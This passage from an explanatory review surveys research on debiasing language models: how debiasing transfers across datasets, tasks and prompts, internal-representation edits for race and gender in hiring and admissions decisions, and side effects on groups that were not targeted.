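where FPR(z) is the false positive rate on texts that contain the identity word z. If the overall rate is 10% and the rates for three words are 10%, 14% and 7%, the total is 7. The table gives this total for artificial sentences built from templates and for real posts from the second dataset. In the first pair of columns, the two datasets are halves of the Gab collection, so the domain doesn't change.

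| | Gab to Gab: templates | Posts | Stormfront to Gab: templates | Posts | Gab to Stormfront: templates | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.5 | 35.6 | 20.0 | 46.4 | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary training on the first | 17.7 | 37.4 | 14.0 | 47.5 | 8.3 | 17.8 |
| Debiased training on the first | 10.0 | 34.3 | 12.2 | 42.7 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| Debiasing on the second dataset | 4.8 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 29.3 | 3.8 | 13.4 |

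In the move from Stormfront to Gab, debiasing itself had little certain effect. The gap on templates fell from 20.0 to 12.2, but ordinary training on Stormfront had already lowered it to 14.0. The remaining drop of 1.8 points is smaller than the variation of about 3 points between the debiased model's runs. When both datasets came from Gab, debiasing accounted for two thirds of the reduction.

The gaps on real posts changed much less. Jin and colleagues consider these gaps less reliable because they are based on far fewer examples. But debiasing directly on the second dataset clearly lowered them, so the measure can detect a large improvement.

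Unlike direct debiasing, debiased transfer didn't make the classifier worse at finding hate speech. On Gab, F1 was 49.9 with debiased transfer and 49.6 with no transfer, but 43.4 with direct debiasing.

In one case, transfer also worked where direct debiasing failed. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers to find toxic tweets, then measured how often the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English, all of which the researchers assumed to be harmless. They debiased with adversarial training, which trains a second classifier to predict the dialect from the model's vectors and trains the model to make that prediction impossible. The false positive rate was 21.2% without transfer and 18.8% after debiased training on another collection of tweets. Direct debiasing with the same method raised it to 22.5%.

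Their explanation for the lasting effect is that debiasing left identity words with little influence on the prediction and made that influence less sensitive to small changes in the weights, so later fine-tuning did not quickly restore it. Freezing the weights lowered the template gap from 12.2 to 7.8 when the model moved from Stormfront to Gab, but it increased bias in the other two cases, and the classifiers became less accurate.

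### From biographies to pronouns

To test gender debiasing on a new task, Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations in Bias in Bios, with adversarial training to hide gender. They then fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns in OntoNotes, and used WinoBias to measure how much better it did on stereotyped sentences than on anti-stereotyped ones.

The difference was 8.0 points for a model never trained on the biographies, 10.5 after ordinary training on them, and 9.3 after debiased training. Debiasing offset about half of the increase caused by the biographies, but skipping them would have produced a fairer system. Comparing only the two models trained on the biographies would not have shown this.

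These results fit the evidence from Steed and colleagues that task data can produce bias on its own. The second dataset was untreated in every transfer experiment, so the model could relearn the associations that the first stage had weakened.

### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

A company that uses a chatbot model only through prompts doesn't fine-tune it again, but it often changes the prompts. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied this setting with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to admit or hire fictional applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Llama hired 60% more Asian than White applicants.

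To calculate their bias score, they pair each set of qualifications with a name from each of the four racial groups and take the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The score is 100 times the average of these standard deviations. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every set of qualifications gets two acceptances and two rejections.

Telling the models to be fair did not work. When Nguyen and Tan added "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" to the prompt, Gemma's score for admissions rose from 13.5 to 19.6. Other instructions made Gemma reject nearly everyone, and most made Llama accept nearly everyone.

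They then looked for the part of Gemma's internal vectors that represents race. Let H(t) be the vector for one applicant at the end of the prompt and H(s) the vector for another. They replaced the first with

H′(t) = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

where P keeps only the component in a candidate subspace (a set of directions) and P⊥ keeps everything else. They adjusted the subspace until the swap changed the model's decisions in the same way as swapping the names. With 500 of the vector's 2,048 dimensions, the two kinds of swap gave the same decision in up to 85% of new cases. To remove the bias, they gave every applicant the average value in this subspace.

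When Nguyen and Tan found the subspace in the same task they were debiasing, averaging cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The table also shows the results of applying the subspace from the original admissions prompt elsewhere. As a control, they removed 500 random dimensions.

| | Original score | Race averaged | Random dimensions removed | Change in acceptance rate after averaging |
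|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, own subspace | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0 (rejected everyone) | +5.0 points |
| Hiring, own subspace | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0 (rejected everyone) | +2.3 |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +20.5 |

Removing the subspace found in admissions reduced bias in hiring, a new task with a similar prompt. However, removing random dimensions achieved about 70% of that reduction, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with race.

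The method failed on a prompt that gave the applicant's profile as a bulleted list. The bias score fell, but only because the acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. The prompt also described a university that accepts 20% of applicants instead of 1%, so the layout may not be the only cause.

Stating each applicant's race reversed the original bias. Gemma accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging the race component reduced this inequality, but replacing the entire vector with an average over all applicants worked almost as well (a score of 5.1), so the improvement can't be credited to the race subspace. In Llama, intervening on the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

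### Removing race and gender throughout the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got much better results on new prompts. They gave larger models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

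The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The commercial models' gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

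Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

Their remedy is a form of projection. They calculated the average internal vectors for texts about each group, using artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and took the difference as the direction for race or gender. While a model reads a CV, they change each vector v to

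v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u

where the sum covers the race and gender directions u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Suppose that texts about women average 3 along the gender direction and texts about men average 7. Ordinary projection would set every vector to 0, which is typical of neither group, while this method sets it to 5. The difference matters in practice, because setting the component to zero left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

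In the four open models, this edit kept the gap below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. The artificial scenarios contained no real CVs or company descriptions, so the edit carried over to a new domain as well as new prompts. To test proxy words, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference.

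The method usually reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 0.5 in Gemma 2, but by 3.7 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so employers who can use a commercial model only through its provider can't apply it. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would normally include.

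### Why one edit carried over and the other did not

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast, and neither tested these differences one at a time. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and Tan edited only one layer at the end of the prompt, while Karvonen and Marks edited every token in every layer. If a new layout makes the model store or use information about race somewhere else, an edit in one place can miss it.

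The size of the edit probably matters too. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender. Nguyen and Tan edited a subspace of 500 dimensions. They fitted it to reproduce decisions under a single template, so it may also have contained information about the template or the applicants' qualifications. Averaging that information in a different prompt could easily disrupt the decision. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using more varied scenarios, which should make details of any one scenario cancel out.

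Their models were also larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 to 3 billion, and they compared only two racial groups instead of four.

The contrast may be partly due to differences in how bias was measured. Suppose a model selects five candidates for interview only when they have Black names and another five only when they have White names. The difference in interview rates is zero, but Nguyen and Tan's score would count all ten cases as unequal treatment. The result below 2.5 points therefore shows that neither group had much of an overall advantage, but the edited models may still have given different answers to the two CVs in some counterfactual pairs.

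### When a treatment helps other groups

Neither edit was meant to help groups it did not target. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit can help such groups, though only for stereotypes about nationalities. They added a token for an imaginary country to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vectors on 500 paragraphs expressing one stereotype, such as that people from the country are always late. This gave them a clear example of the stereotype to trace through the model. They then found the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to stereotyped answers, and set those heads' output to zero.

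After doing this for five stereotypes, they tested the models on 45 others about real countries, such as "Indian people love discounts". GPT-4o rated how stereotyped each answer was, from 0 to 3. The edited models were also prompted to avoid stereotypes, so the table shows the effect of that prompt alone.

| | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
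| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Removing the heads clearly helped in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but the prompt produced most of the improvement in every model except Gemma, where removing them added nothing. Islam and colleagues take the results as evidence that different stereotypes share the same components. That may be true of national stereotypes, but they did not test whether removing these heads also reduces bias about race, gender or age.

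Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, did test other attributes. They adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, describes someone who contradicts it, and adds details about that person. They fine-tuned models on worked examples, or had a model answer a question and then revise its answer by following the exercise's steps.

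All five exercises also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias on other attributes when their examples came only from gender. The largest reduction was 14.8%, although the paper elsewhere gives the same figure in percentage points. Teaching a general procedure could plausibly produce this carry-over, because the steps for questioning a stereotype are the same whether it concerns women or older people.

Much of the method's benefit came from the revision step, and training alone produced smaller and less consistent gains. A model that revises every answer may therefore be following the instruction to revise rather than applying anything it learned from examples about gender. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well.

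The same procedure may not suit every attribute, even when researchers look for each bias separately. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) edited Gemma 2 9B using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features. They removed either features that contributed to a biased answer or features that tended to be active when a particular group was present.

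Removing the contributing features reduced stereotypes about which professions suit people of different races and genders, and the model could still recognise the groups that names suggested. For stereotypes based on education, removing them increased overall bias, and the other method worked better. A developer who validated the first method on race and gender and then applied it to education could increase the model's bias.

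### When reducing one bias raises another

Debiasing can also harm groups the developer did not consider. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models on BBQ questions about gender and tested them on the benchmark's other categories. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Average accuracy across all questions rose for every category in every model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct.

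| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

The loss on physical appearance was statistically significant in all three models. It didn't show in the overall average because accuracy rose by 9 to 25 points on appearance questions whose text gives the answer. The models had become more likely to name a person, which lowers accuracy when the text doesn't give the answer. Half of the training questions rewarded naming a person, so this side effect is unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improved on both kinds of race question.

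A drop in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because a model that wrongly answers an ambiguous question could choose either person. Paraschou and colleagues report only whether the answer was correct. They trained and tested on the same benchmark, so some of the general improvement may come from practice with its format.

The positive results from Raj and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. Both studies found improvements beyond gender in their combined results, and a single bias score for each attribute could hide a difference between results on ambiguous and clear questions.

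Chand and colleagues found side effects more often. Besides the two forms of projection described earlier, Chand and colleagues tested a prompt and a method called BiasEdit, which changes a model's weights. Each of their 160 runs targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and they measured the result on all four. They combined StereoSet's language score, L, and stereotype score, S, into

ICAT = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

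A perfect model scores 100. The score for the targeted attribute improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs, while the scores for the other attributes got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

The combined score makes it hard to tell how much of this was a change in bias. If L falls from 90 to 80 while S stays at 60, the score drops from 72 to 64, even though the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. Stereotyping can also fall while the language score gets worse. In one of the three largest reductions in stereotyping on an untargeted attribute, the language score dropped by more than 20%. Religion had both the best and the worst side effects, perhaps because StereoSet has so few items on it.

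Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between concepts. Much Western writing about religion also discusses ethnicity and gender roles, so changing how a model represents one of these subjects is likely to affect how it represents the others.

Reducing several biases at once doesn't reliably make debiasing carry over. Jin and colleagues trained a model on Stormfront posts and tweets together to reduce bias against identity words and dialect, then fine-tuned it on Gab. When they used the penalty on particular words for both biases, the template gap for identity words was 12.3, about the same as with no debiasing before fine-tuning. When they used adversarial training for dialect instead, the gap rose to 21.3. In another experiment they added gender as a third bias, and in one version five of six runs produced a model that resolved pronouns poorly, with an F1 below 46 instead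 of the usual 76 or so.

### What is known about masking and swapping

Most of this evidence comes from methods other than masking words or swapping groups in training text. Nguyen and Tan, Karvonen and Marks, Islam and colleagues, and Shan and Mueller edited the internals of already trained models. Raj and colleagues, and Paraschou and colleagues, trained models on examples of good answers.

In the closest test of masking, Jin and colleagues used a simple baseline that set the vectors of the identity words to zero in RoBERTa, then fine-tuned it normally. On Gab, the template gap fell from 20.0 to 12.0, almost exactly what debiased transfer achieved, but F1 fell from 49.6 to 43.8. On Stormfront, the gap fell from 11.5 to 8.2 and F1 from 53.7 to 50.0.

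The same method failed for dialect. When Jin and colleagues zeroed words common in African American English, the false positive rate on tweets in that dialect rose from 21.2% to 37.6%. The rate was 19.0% when the model had first been through ordinary training on other tweets. They did not use the method for resolving pronouns, because a model can't work out whom "she" refers to without the word "she". These results are weak evidence about how masking would affect a current chatbot, because RoBERTa is so small.

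The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether the benefits of swapping carry over. The benefit of swapping during pretraining partly persisted after fine-tuning in Webster and colleagues' models but did not extend to the TPR gaps in biographies. Kondapally and colleagues' training on pairs of dialects did not consistently help when the format changed.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a method for chatbots that is closely related to data augmentation. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, they trained the model to give equally good responses to both prompts.

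Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage a model to respond equally well to different groups. In the version Demir and colleagues used, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours those that score above the average for that prompt. Training never compares the responses to a woman's request with those to a man's. In their experiments, it improved responses overall but widened the difference in quality between groups. The reward model contributed to this because it gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man.

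One of their remedies adds a penalty of

½(μ − μ′)²

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the responses to the two prompts. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.02. But because the reward model may favour one prompt regardless of the response, a difference in reward doesn't always mean a difference in quality. The improved version therefore changes the responses to the man's prompt so that they refer to a woman, and scores both sets under the woman's prompt. It then does the same in the other direction. A simple program makes these changes, for example turning "The female patient should schedule a follow-up" into the same advice for a male patient.

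Comparing rewards, rather than requiring identical wording, avoids penalising harmless differences such as a pronoun. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups without lowering response quality, and that the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant. The models were trained on open-ended requests but also treated groups more consistently on multiple-choice tests, which is evidence that the debiasing carried over to a new kind of task.

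It provides less evidence about transfer to new groups, because all the training pairs concern race or gender. Extending the method to disability would require a program that can change the group in a response without changing anything else, which is as hard as doing so in training text.
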